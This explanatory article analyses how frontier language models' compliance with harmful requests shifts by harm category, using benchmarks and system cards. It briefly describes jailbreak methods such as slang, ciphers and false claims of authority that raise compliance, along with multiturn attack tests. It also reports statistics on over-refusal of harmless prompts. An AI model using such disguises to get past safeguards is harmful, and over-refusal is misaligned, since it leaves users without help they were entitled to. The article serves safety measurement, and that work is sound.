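# How compliance with harmful requests changed by harm category in frontier language models

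## Harm categories and what a compliance rate measures

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, can write weapon instructions, phishing emails, racist pamphlets or encouragement to someone thinking of suicide as readily as they write useful text. Their developers train them to refuse such requests and often add filters. How often a model still complies depends on the kind of harm, and compliance has changed unevenly across model generations. A common summary is that newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have become stricter about biological and chemical weapons and looser about sexual content and fiction, with no clear pattern elsewhere. Testing that summary requires measuring compliance separately for each kind of harm.

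A harm category is a class of requests, such as those involving self-harm or hate, that a developer or a benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring rule) scores separately. The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests in a test set that the model fulfils. OpenAI and Anthropic publish scores for each category in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, and academic groups run their own tests.

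Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built the list of harm categories in *SORRY-Bench* by merging those of ten earlier safety datasets. They broke up vague headings such as "Illegal Activities" into narrower ones such as fraud and animal-related crimes, and had GPT-4 sort the old prompts into the new categories. Four of them read the prompts that did not fit, and added or split categories until they agreed that the list needed no more changes. The final list has 44 categories with ten prompts each. Equal numbers avoid an imbalance in the older datasets, which together held about three times as many prompts on fraud as on self-harm and so tilted any overall score towards fraud.

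*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) bases its taxonomy of harms on 8 government frameworks from the European Union, the United States and China, and on 16 corporate policies. The taxonomy divides 4 broad classes of risk into 16 categories, then 45, then 314 narrow ones. The benchmark covers them with 5,694 prompts.

Both lists include requests that most people would not call dangerous. Some of Zeng and colleagues' prompts are requests to decide a loan application from a customer's profile, and ten of Xie and colleagues' are requests for legal advice. Most models answered both kinds. OpenAI's GPT-4o fulfilled 30% of Xie and colleagues' prompts, but this does not mean it helped with 30% of the requests about crimes. Across the 56 models Xie and colleagues tested, compliance averaged 9% to 11% for harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026),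 in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, found a similar difference between categories when they gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. The models declined 95% of requests about violent crimes and 47% of requests for specialized advice.

Compliance also varies within narrow categories. In Zeng and colleagues' test, models rejected hate speech more consistently than any other category, yet many of the models that refused to write hate speech about age would write it about occupation or genetic information. Within the self-injury category, models refused prompts about cutting less often than prompts about suicide or eating disorders. A single figure for "self-harm" is therefore an average that depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the model.

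### Direct and disguised requests

A direct request asks for something harmful without disguise or tricks meant to defeat safeguards. Xie and colleagues started with 440 direct prompts and rewrote each in 20 ways, using slang, misspellings, other languages, ciphers and persuasion techniques. The same model's compliance rate varied widely with the phrasing. GPT-4o's rate rose from 30% on the direct prompts to 95% when the request included a misrepresentation. Putting the request into Morse code cut the rate by 20 points, but this doesn't indicate better safeguards, because models mostly failed to follow the encoded instruction and the graders counted their nonsensical replies as refusals.

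Compliance with direct requests reflects what the developer and the model treat as acceptable, so it is better evidence of whether that standard has changed more for one kind of harm than for another. Results on disguised requests show how hard a safeguard is to get around. Some published tests mix the two. Zeng and colleagues added versions of their prompts in uncommon dialects and versions that claim the backing of an authority, a persuasion technique that raised compliance in Xie and colleagues' experiment. Refusal rates from their benchmark therefore partly measure resistance to persuasion.

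The rates in these tables also depend on how responses were graded, usually by other language models. Xie and colleagues count a response as compliance if it contains substantial content that serves the harmful purpose, even if it includes disclaimers or apologies. Zeng and colleagues score help as 0, refusal as 1 and an ambiguous answer as 0.5. Their refusal rate counts only the 1s, so subtracting it from 100 overstates compliance. Li and colleagues separate full compliance (17% of responses) from partial compliance (4%), so the compliance rate is 17% or 21% depending on whether partial compliance counts. In a category with only ten prompts, one changed answer moves the rate by ten points.

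### When the policy line moves

A category's compliance rate can change between two model generations because the developer changes its written rules on what output is allowed, because the model itself responds differently, or because a separate classifier stops requests before an answer reaches the user.

Xie and colleagues recorded a shift in one such line. Their list separates requests for advice on adult content from requests to generate sexually explicit content. Most earlier versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rejected most of the ten requests for advice, whereas GPT-4o fulfilled most of them but refused all ten requests for explicit content. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document published in May 2024 that sets out how its models should behave, allowed discussion of adult topics but ruled out erotica.

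A compliance rate registers that change, but a score that asks whether the model broke the rules may not. OpenAI's main measure, first called not_unsafe and later the safe completion rate, checks in OpenAI's words that the model "did not produce output that is disallowed under the relevant OpenAI policy". Suppose that a test set holds $N$ harmful requests, that the model fulfils $V$ of them in breach of the policy, and that it fulfils another $P$ which the policy permits. Then the compliance rate is $C = (V + P)/N$, the policy score is $S = 1 - V/N$, and

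$$S = 1 - C + P/N.$$

When the policy forbids everything in the set, $P$ is zero and the two measures add up to 100%. If a model fulfils 5 of 100 forbidden requests for sexual writing, its compliance rate is 5% and its policy score is 95%. If the developer then permits 60 of those requests, and the next model fulfils all 60 plus 5 of the 40 still forbidden, compliance rises to 65% while the policy score stays at 95%. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any category. A stricter policy has the opposite effect, and an unchanged model will get a lower policy score under it.

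OpenAI's scores come from its Production Benchmarks, a set of deliberately difficult conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, which it introduced because results on its earlier, easier set had become "relatively saturated". OpenAI built the new set around cases that its existing models were handling badly, so the error rates are far from those in ordinary traffic. It also warns, in the GPT-5.4 card, that the figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the figures at launch. Comparing scores within one card is therefore safer than comparing them across cards. The blogger thezvi complains in *GPT-5.6* that changes in method have made many measurements in that model's card incompatible with those in earlier cards.

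### The model and the filter in front of it

Training can change a category's compliance rate even when the policy stays the same. OpenAI's safe-completion training, for example, rewards the most helpful answer within policy instead of a choice between full help and refusal. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which compares successive releases on repeated tests, reports that updated GPT and Claude models gave substantially fewer default refusals than their predecessors. It also cautions that a refusal gets the lowest harm rating, so a model that refuses often looks harmless for that reason alone.

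A model's refusal rate can rise because it detects more harmful requests or because it refuses more harmless or permitted ones, which is called over-refusal. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured both in biology, using 47 sets of three protein-design tasks. The tasks in each set were identical in form, but the target was a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one from the most tightly controlled organisms and toxins. Models were scored with Youden's J, the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7 would have looked safer than earlier versions by refusal rate alone, but on the same 141 prompts its J was 65% lower, with no gain in detecting the most dangerous tier.

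Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code. They take this as a sign that a few standard templates were applied along the access path, not that the model weighed each case, so they do not attribute the result to Opus 4.7's training. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, distinguishes model-level refusal, where the model declines in words, from system-level refusal, where the system blocks the request outright. System-level refusals usually come from a classifier safeguard, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and can block them whatever the main model would have done.

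*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) gives good figures for how much of a refusal rate comes from the classifier, although its purpose was to test whether a model that has just refused a large request becomes more likely to grant a smaller one. To collect refusals, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks to six models, once each, and used the returned status codes to separate classifier blocks from refusals the model wrote. A written refusal counted only if two judge models from other companies agreed on it.

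OR-Bench-Hard, one of the ten benchmarks, consists of 1,319 prompts that look unsafe but are labeled harmless, so every refusal is an over-refusal. Anthropic's classifier blocked 17.4% of them before Claude Opus 5 could finish an answer, and Opus 5 itself refused another 6.2%. The overall refusal rate is the sum, 23.6%, so the classifier accounted for about three quarters (73.7%) of the refusals. Its share is quite different on sets of harmful prompts, as the table shows for Opus 5 (the totals add Jordan's two columns).

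| Prompt set | Blocked by classifier | Refused in words | Total | Classifier's share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench-Hard (labelled harmless) | 17.4% | 6.2% | 23.6% | 74% |
| StrongREJECT (harmful) | 16.3% | 80.8% | 97.1% | 17% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 34.6% | 59.7% | 94.3% | 37% |
| All 7,664 prompts | 10.4% | 10.3% | 20.7% | 50% |

Leaving out the blocks changes how the models compare. Opus 5 was the least over-cautious of the six on OR-Bench-Hard by written refusals alone. When blocks are counted too, it ranks third from the top, behind Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, neither of which had any blocks at the input. On HarmBench, leaving out the blocks makes Opus 5 look worse than it is. Its written refusal rate of 59.7% might suggest that it complied with four harmful requests in ten, but the true figure is at most 5.7%. Jordan's numbers come from one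 response per prompt from the services as they stood in August 2026, so small differences between models mean little, but gaps this large are not due to chance.

These filters also tend to target particular subjects. *DEPUTYBENCH*, a safety test for AI agents that do company work, recorded ten runs that vendors' filters stopped, nine of them at the agent's first call to the model (*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026)). Six of the ten involved Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Anthropic's system labelled all six "cyber". There were so few blocks that excluding them changed no model's safety ranking. Still, a classifier that covers computer attacks but not hate speech can lower compliance in the first category alone, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

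### Tightened, loosened, diverged

A category has tightened when a newer model's compliance rate in it is lower than its predecessor's on the same test set with the same grading, and loosened when the rate is higher. A classifier block counts as a refusal, since the user gets nothing either way. Two categories have diverged when their rates changed by clearly different amounts between the same two models, for example when one rose and the other fell, or when only one changed. Divergence is $\Delta C_a - \Delta C_b$, the change in category $a$'s compliance rate minus the change in category $b$'s, in percentage points.

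OpenAI's move from GPT-4 to GPT-4o is a small example of how the choice of categories affects the results. Compliance with requests for adult-content advice went from low to high. Compliance with requests for explicit sexual content was zero for GPT-4o, so it cannot have risen. A coarser list would have merged these similar categories, and the table would have shown only a mild loosening on "sexual content".

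Two categories diverge when the gap between their compliance rates widens over time. The models in Li and colleagues' study declined requests about violent crimes twice as often as requests for specialized advice, but the study measured that gap at one moment, and it could have been just as wide two years earlier. A model's current rate also limits how far it can move. If a model already refuses 98 of 100 direct requests, its compliance rate can fall by at most two points but rise by up to 98. Where a developer publishes only a policy score, a higher score means fewer breaches of the policy in force, so readers can't tell whether the category tightened or loosened without checking that the policy stayed the same.

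## What the developers' own tables show, category by category

OpenAI's longest like-for-like series is a table of six ChatGPT models tested on the same eight categories of the Production Benchmarks. It comes from the card OpenAI published on 6 August 2026, when it put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT, Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers and Luna for free users.

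OpenAI tested the models without the product's filters. It used their lowest reasoning settings because most people use ChatGPT that way. The table below shows failure rates, calculated as 100% minus each score. A failure is a response that violated the policy in force at the time.

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 (May update) | GPT-5.5 (June update) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | Change, 5.3 Instant to Sol (points) |
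|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 9.9% | 8.7% | 4.1% | 3.3% | 4.1% | 4.3% | −5.8 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 6.6% | 4.3% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.0% | −6.3 |
| Extremism | 5.7% | 7.5% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 9.4% | 7.5% | +3.7 |
| Hate | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 1.8% | 3.5% | +1.8 |
| Self-harm | 15.4% | 15.6% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 6.6% | 6.8% | −8.8 |
| Gore | 18.8% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 17.3% | 23.5% | 13.5% | +4.7 |
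| Sexual content | 11.2% | 16.4% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 2.6% | −2.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.8% | 17.1% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 7.8% | 3.4% | −5.0 |

From GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol, failures fell in five categories and rose in three. They nearly disappeared for nonviolent illicit behaviour and fell by more than half for self-harm, but rose for gore and extremism. The gap between gore and self-harm failures widened from 3.4 points to 16.9.

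Whether Sol improved depends on which earlier model it is compared with. Sol did 16 points better on gore than GPT-5.5 Instant, which did badly in that category. Compared with the model it replaced, the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, Sol did worse in six of the eight categories and better only on nonviolent illicit behaviour and hate. Nonviolent illicit behaviour is the only category in which each model up to Sol improved on the one before it.

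Luna and Sol, released on the same day, differ enough to make generalizing about GPT-5.6 difficult. Luna failed 13.5% of the gore tests and Sol failed 23.5%. That ten-point gap is twice the change from GPT-5.3 Instant to Sol. On sexual content, Luna failed 2.6% of the tests and Sol failed 8.6%.

The test set also favours newer models, because OpenAI built it from conversations that its existing models were handling badly. Some of those bad answers would have been due to chance, so a later model will do better on the same conversations even if it is no safer overall. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in a different test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol score poorly on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts partly because attackers designed those prompts to beat earlier models. The falls in the table therefore probably overstate the real improvement.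 The rises in gore and extremism are harder to dismiss because they occurred despite this bias, though the extremism set is very small.

The August card also has a smaller table for requests that combine text with an image, and three categories changed in the same direction there as in the main table. From GPT-5.3 Instant to Sol, failures on self-harm fell from 12.9% to 7.7%, while failures on extremism rose from 1.1% to 5.0% and on hate from 0.2% to 1.4%. Failures on erotic content rose from 0.2% to 1.4%, the opposite direction from the main table.

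### Which changes are larger than chance

OpenAI compares Sol and Luna with only one predecessor, the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant. It calls Sol "comparable" in every category except gore and sexual content, by which it means that it found no statistically significant difference. Sol did worse in both exceptions, with failures rising from 17.3% to 23.5% for gore and from 3.0% to 8.6% for sexual content. Luna's only exception is gore, where it did better. The scores leave out a product filter that OpenAI says is meant to stop graphic erotic content before it reaches users.

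No significance test covers the longer comparison, from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol. The table also omits the number of conversations in each category, but some of these numbers can be inferred from the scores. All six extremism scores match three, four or five failures in a set of 53 conversations, and no smaller set fits. The hate scores fit a set of 57, and the scores for nonviolent illicit behaviour fit a set of 304 or 305.

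At those sample sizes, extremism failures rose from three bad answers (5.7%) to five (9.4%), while bad answers on nonviolent illicit behaviour fell from 20 to one.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, names the test it uses, an exact paired McNemar test. It looks only at the conversations on which two models got different verdicts. If the models are equally safe, each of those conversations is as likely to favour one model as the other, like a coin toss. When $d$ conversations differ and all of them favour the same model, the probability of a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, is

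$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^d.$$

With five such conversations, $p$ is 0.063, and with six it is 0.031. A new model must therefore have at least six more failures than the old one for the decline to be significant at the usual 5% threshold.

For extremism, this check is very weak at detecting a decline. The June update failed three of the 53 conversations. A successor could fail eight (15.1%) and OpenAI would still call it comparable. The improvement on nonviolent illicit behaviour is real, at least on this set of conversations. Even if the one conversation that Sol failed was one that GPT-5.3 Instant passed, Sol would have done better on 20 of the 21 conversations where their results differed. The chance of a split that lopsided between equally safe models is about 1 in 48,000.

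The May card illustrates how much the size of the set matters. OpenAI did not mark GPT-5.5 Instant's 7.7-point rise in failures on hate over GPT-5.3 Instant as significant, although it did mark a smaller rise of 5.1 points on sexual content.

### Why tables from different cards cannot be joined

The May card includes two older models that the August card does not, GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.2 Instant, so joining the two tables would give a longer series. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant appear in both, which lets us check whether the tables are comparable. These are their failure rates in each card.

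| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant, May card | GPT-5.3 Instant, August card | GPT-5.5 Instant, May card | GPT-5.5 Instant, August card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 7.5% | 9.9% | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 7.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 7.5% |
| Hate | 9.6% | 0.0% | 17.3% | 0.0% |
| Self-harm | 11.6% | 15.4% | 12.2% | 15.6% |
| Gore | 13.3% | 18.8% | 29.7% | 39.6% |
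| Sexual content | 14.3% | 11.2% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 15.5% | 12.8% | 19.0% | 17.1% |

Comparing results across cards is most misleading for hate. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.827 in the May card and 1.000 in the August card. Within the May card, hate failures rose from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 17.3% for GPT-5.5 Instant. Within the August card, they rose from zero for GPT-5.3 Instant to 1.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet comparing GPT-5.1 Instant's result in the May card with Sol's in the August card would show an improvement of about six points.

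The image tests have the same problem. GPT-5.3 Instant failed 0.7% of the self-harm requests with images according to the May card and 12.9% according to the August card.

OpenAI advises against comparing scores across cards because its policies, graders and datasets change. The table also suggests that the differences come from changes to the tests. On most categories, the two models' scores changed by nearly the same amount between the cards. Self-harm failures were 3.8 points higher in August for one model and 3.4 for the other, and sexual content failures were 3.1 and 3.0 points lower. A new set of conversations or a stricter or more lenient grader could easily have this effect. Model updates could in principle account for some of the differences, since OpenAI scores the latest versions of older models, but separate updates to two different models would be unlikely to produce such similar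 changes.

Category names change as well. In May OpenAI merged its hate and harassment categories into one and renamed its "violence" category "gore". The gore policy covers only graphic or gratuitous content. Violent roleplay and help with actual violence fall under violent illicit behaviour, so the old "violence" score and the new violent illicit score come from different tests and aren't comparable.

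The changes from one model to the next differ much less between the two cards than the failure rates themselves do. Between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, the failure rate on sexual content rose by 5.1 points in the May card and 5.2 in the August card, and the rate on gore rose by 16.4 and 20.8. The changes match about this closely in six categories. They match less closely for hate and extremism, which seem to have the smallest test sets. The failure rate on hate rose by 7.7 points in the May card and not at all in the August card.

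The May card compares GPT-5.1 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant, and the August card compares GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.6 Sol. In both, failures fell for violent illicit behaviour, nonviolent illicit behaviour and self-harm, and rose for extremism, hate and gore. Failures in the two sexual categories rose in the May card, by 12.6 points for sexual content and 11.4 for content involving minors, and fell in the August card. The periods overlap, so the two cards are not fully independent, but it would be odd for six of eight directions to match if the changes were only noise.

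OpenAI's frequent releases make the problem worse. After the October 2026 card discussed below, it published an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October and a *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. To follow compliance for more than a few months, a reader has to use the changes within each card.

### GPT-6 Astra and the October 2026 update

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on 3 September 2026. In the model's card, OpenAI widened its main measure, the safe completion rate, to cover actions as well as answers, which matters for a model that can browse, run code and use other software. OpenAI says Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all its safety evaluations.

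"As well as" in that sentence can include a lower score. Astra's hate score fell on requests with images, but OpenAI discounts the fall because it is not statistically significant. The test sets for hate and extremism seem to be small, so a summary like this could be consistent with a fair amount of change in either category.

OpenAI reports that Astra responds safely to harmful requests more often than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, and is also more helpful on legitimate ones. If so, Astra's better safety scores did not come from refusing more. OpenAI also says Astra is less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats to its answers. OpenAI ran these tests itself, using its own definition of a legitimate request.

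Astra's compliance rate within a category also depends on the user. OpenAI trained it to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, and it has stricter limits for users under 18. An outside tester with an ordinary account measures compliance under only one of these settings.

On 7 October OpenAI published the card for the ChatGPT versions of its next two models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻 covered the free release of GPT-6 in *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), which lists the results that got significantly worse for adults. The table converts these to failure rates and adds GPT-5.3 Instant's rates from the August card.

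| Model and category | GPT-5.6 version | GPT-6 version | Change (points) | GPT-5.3 Instant, August card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, self-harm | 6.6% | 10.4% | +3.8 | 15.4% |
| Luna, self-harm | 6.8% | 9.9% | +3.1 | 15.4% |
| Luna, gore | 13.3% | 18.8% | +5.5 | 18.8% |
| Luna, sexual content | 2.9% | 10.1% | +7.2 | 11.2% |

The last column combines scores from two cards, which is normally a mistake. The risk is smaller here because the October scores for the GPT-5.6 models almost match those in the August card. The self-harm scores are unchanged for both models, and Luna's scores for gore and sexual content differ by 0.2 and 0.3 points. If the tests are as similar as that suggests, GPT-6 Sol lost 3.8 of the 8.8 points that OpenAI had gained on self-harm since GPT-5.3 Instant. GPT-6 Luna's gore score is the same as GPT-5.3 Instant's.

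OpenAI attributes the declines to the models' greater willingness to answer informational questions on sensitive subjects. It says its human reviewers found that most of the answers that broke the rules were of low severity. It also notes that some of the results leave out the product's protections.

The explanation is plausible for self-harm, where a factual question about methods or medication can be very close to a dangerous one. It is less clearly right for gore, because the gore policy covers graphic description, not information. The severity claim can't be checked from the scores, which count mild and serious breaches alike. Since permitted information counts as a pass, the models must have broken OpenAI's own policy more often for the score to fall. The article also reports declines on several of the tests for users under 18.

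The same two models resisted attack better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's multiturn jailbreak tests, where an attacker adapts to the model's answers over a conversation. This held however many attempts the attacker had. A model can therefore become harder to jailbreak while breaking the rules more often when no jailbreak is used.

The October models also write much longer answers. On a medical test, Luna's average answer grew from 2,920 characters to 5,289. Longer answers have more room for a sentence that breaks a rule, which could explain some of the decline, but a pass-or-fail score cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of willingness to comply.

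### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic's system cards report the share of harmful requests that get a harmless response, both overall and by category. The overall rate was 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 (2025) and 97.84% for Claude Mythos Preview (2026). The Opus models released between them scored higher than Mythos Preview.

Anthropic had newly added controlled substances to its list of categories, and a new category can lower an overall rate even when nothing else has changed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a test has fifteen categories of equal size and a model gives harmless responses to 99% of the requests in each. If the developer adds a sixteenth category of the same size where the model's rate is only 81%, the overall rate drops to 97.9%. A small decline in every category could produce the same figure, so the overall rate alone cannot show which happened.

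Readers also cannot use Anthropic's rates to rank its models against OpenAI's, because a 6% failure rate on OpenAI's Production Benchmarks may correspond to a far lower rate on ordinary harmful requests. Anthropic's overall rate mainly shows that its models have had little room to improve since Opus 4, which had a failure rate of 2.7%, compared with 2.2% for Mythos Preview. When the overall rate changes this little, it can easily hide large changes in a single category.

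Google and xAI have published less. Google's model cards for Gemini have typically given the change from an earlier model in broad measures such as text safety, image safety, tone and unjustified refusals. They do not break text safety down by kind of harm, and without a starting level, readers cannot tell how often the model complies. xAI's cards for the Grok 4 models gave an overall rate at which the model answered harmful requests, plus results for the filters on biology and chemistry. Readers could not tell from either company's format if a model had become stricter about self-harm and looser about hate.

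### An outside test across releases

Developers choose their own conversations, graders and policies, so an outside test on a fixed set of prompts is valuable even if it is small. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* used 726 prompts written by professional red-teamers, people who try to provoke harmful output. The researchers gave the prompts first to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus, and later to their successors, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. Human raters, not language models, judged how harmful the answers were.

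The newer GPT and Claude models complied with the prompts more often than their predecessors, while the Pixtral and Qwen models improved modestly. The Claude models were still the safest, largely because they refused so often.

This result may not contradict the gains in OpenAI's table, because the two tests cover different periods and use different prompts. GPT-5 came before GPT-5.3 Instant, so the outside test covers the period that the August card leaves out. Its red-teamers were trying to defeat the models' safeguards, and the October models showed that resistance to attack and behaviour on plain requests can move in opposite directions. The test is weaker evidence about any one category of direct request than about the general point that newer models are not automatically safer.

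## Biological and chemical weapons

Newer models are often described as stricter about biological and chemical weapons. The category tables in OpenAI's system cards have no row for either subject, so they can't be used to check this. Better evidence comes from the safeguards that developers added on known dates, and from outside researchers who asked models of different generations the same biology questions.

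### When the safeguards arrived

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of security measures and safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires ASL-3 once a model may be able to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without these protections.

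OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it designated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on the web, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its own safety framework. High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same designation as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI has kept the designation since, and in 2026 all the GPT-5.6 models were High in biology and chemistry.

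The designations came with safeguards. Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers run in real time and can block an exchange about chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic has deployed them with all its recent frontier models (Anthropic, 2026), though vetted researchers can get exemptions. Developers can also suspend users or, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra, give flagged users less help. OpenAI also changed how it trains its models to respond to dangerous requests.

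In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with extra classifiers that respond to biology and chemistry, among other subjects. When one of these classifiers triggers in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app tells the user. The developer API blocks the request by default and gives a reason. The same question can therefore get an answer in the app and a refusal in the API, which makes it hard to define a single compliance rate for Fable 5.

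Anthropic introduced these classifiers because its models were getting close to its next threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 concluded that the model could not raise a second-tier state's weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one, but called this finding less clear than the company would like. By June 2026, Anthropic had redefined the threshold around whether a model could replace the few world-leading specialists who can develop novel weapons. It judged, again with less confidence than before, that Mythos 5 fell short of this threshold, but said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

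All of this dates the safeguards. It doesn't show how often the models answered dangerous questions before and after.

### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI's older method, refusal training, treats each request as either allowed or forbidden, and the model learns to help as fully as it can or decline. This works when a request is plainly malicious, but it works badly for dual-use requests, because a student and an attacker can ask the same question about how a disease spreads. The wording doesn't show who is asking, so the model may give an attacker every detail or refuse a student.

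Safe-completion training grades the answer and leaves the user's intent aside. It has two parts:

1. The safety policy sets a limit on what an answer may contain. A general explanation can be within the limit when a detailed, usable procedure on the same subject is not.
2. Among the answers that stay within the limit, the training favours the most helpful one.

If $x$ is the request, $A(x)$ the set of answers that the policy permits and $H(x, y)$ the helpfulness of answer $y$, the goal is

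$$\max_{y \in A(x)} H(x, y).$$

A refusal always complies with the policy but scores low on helpfulness, so the model has a reason to refuse only when it can't say anything more useful without breaking the rules. The student from the example and the attacker both get an explanation of how the disease spreads, but neither gets the procedure.

OpenAI tested safe-completion training by comparing GPT-5's reasoning version with o3, an earlier reasoning model it had trained to refuse, and by running controlled experiments. OpenAI reports that in both tests the training made the models safer, especially on dual-use prompts, made the remaining failures less severe and made the answers substantially more helpful. The GPT-5 card gives no scores for these gains. The controlled experiments are the stronger evidence, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides their safety training. GPT-5's fast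 version also did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests for help with violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, which OpenAI credits to the new training as well.

Safe completions make refusal rates harder to interpret. A grader that looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that" will count a safe completion as compliance, while one that checks for the dangerous detail will count it as a refusal.

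### Refusal rates across model generations

The best evidence on whether models became stricter in this category comes from *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test by the nonprofit SecureBio. *BioTIER* gave 542 biology prompts to 52 models from ten developers, ten times each. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand. Models are meant to refuse 398 of them when the general public asks. Of these, 249 cover the most dangerous subjects and 149 cover research that vetted scientists should still be able to discuss. The other 144 prompts are harmless, though many touch on sensitive subjects.

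A response counted as a refusal if the provider's filter stopped it or if a majority of three judge models found that the requested substance was missing. An answer with warnings attached still counted as an answer, whereas a general overview in place of the requested detail counted as a refusal. Safe completions therefore count as refusals here. (Marshall and colleagues use the word "compliance" for following their policy, so a high compliance score on the dangerous prompts means that the model refused.)

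| Developer | Earlier models | High-risk prompts refused | Later models | High-risk prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 series | about 9–12% | Gemini 3 series | about 45–54% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 series | about 11–26% | GPT-5 series | about 47–73% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.1% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% |

All three changes are large and go in the direction that the common summary predicts. For the Anthropic models, the cause may be the ASL-3 protections. Claude Opus 4, which has them, refused more than 90% of the high-risk prompts, while Sonnet 4, released the same day without them, refused 28.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model also released without them, refused 41.1%. Marshall and colleagues attribute the gap to the protections. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 also differ in size, but size alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points. Sonnet 4.6, which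 has the protections, refused more than any other model, including the larger Opus versions.

Refusals at Anthropic rose in a single step. The later Opus models, up to Opus 4.8, all refused between 90% and 96% of the high-risk prompts, which left little room for further increases.

By contrast, the refusal rate of OpenAI's models did not visibly change with GPT-5's High designation. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025 before the designation, refused 73.1% of the high-risk prompts. GPT-5 refused 73.4%, and GPT-5.4, from 2026, refused 73.3%. The increase came earlier, between the GPT-4 models and the reasoning models that preceded GPT-5. However, Marshall and colleagues tested all the models in 2026, and OpenAI may have added filters to o3 after its release. If so, o3 refused less in April 2025 than in these tests.

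OpenAI's o3 answered at most 97.8% of the harmless prompts, while GPT-5 was in the group that answered about 98% or more. The gain is small, but it fits OpenAI's account of safe-completion training as a way to make models more helpful without making them less safe.

Google's safeguards changed most abruptly. Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro as below the critical level for weapons of mass destruction, although Gemini 3 Pro reached a lower alert threshold, and it deployed precautionary safeguards with both. Marshall and colleagues found in their first run that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused fewer than half of the high-risk prompts. On 2 July 2026, only weeks after the first runs, they repeated the test on four models with the same prompts and grading.

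| Model | First run | 2 July 2026 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | +0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −14.9 |

In the first run, none of Gemini's refusals came from a filter in the API, but in July almost all of them did. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes the rise in refusals to these new filters. Google tightened safeguards in this category with little change in Gemini's answers to harmless prompts.

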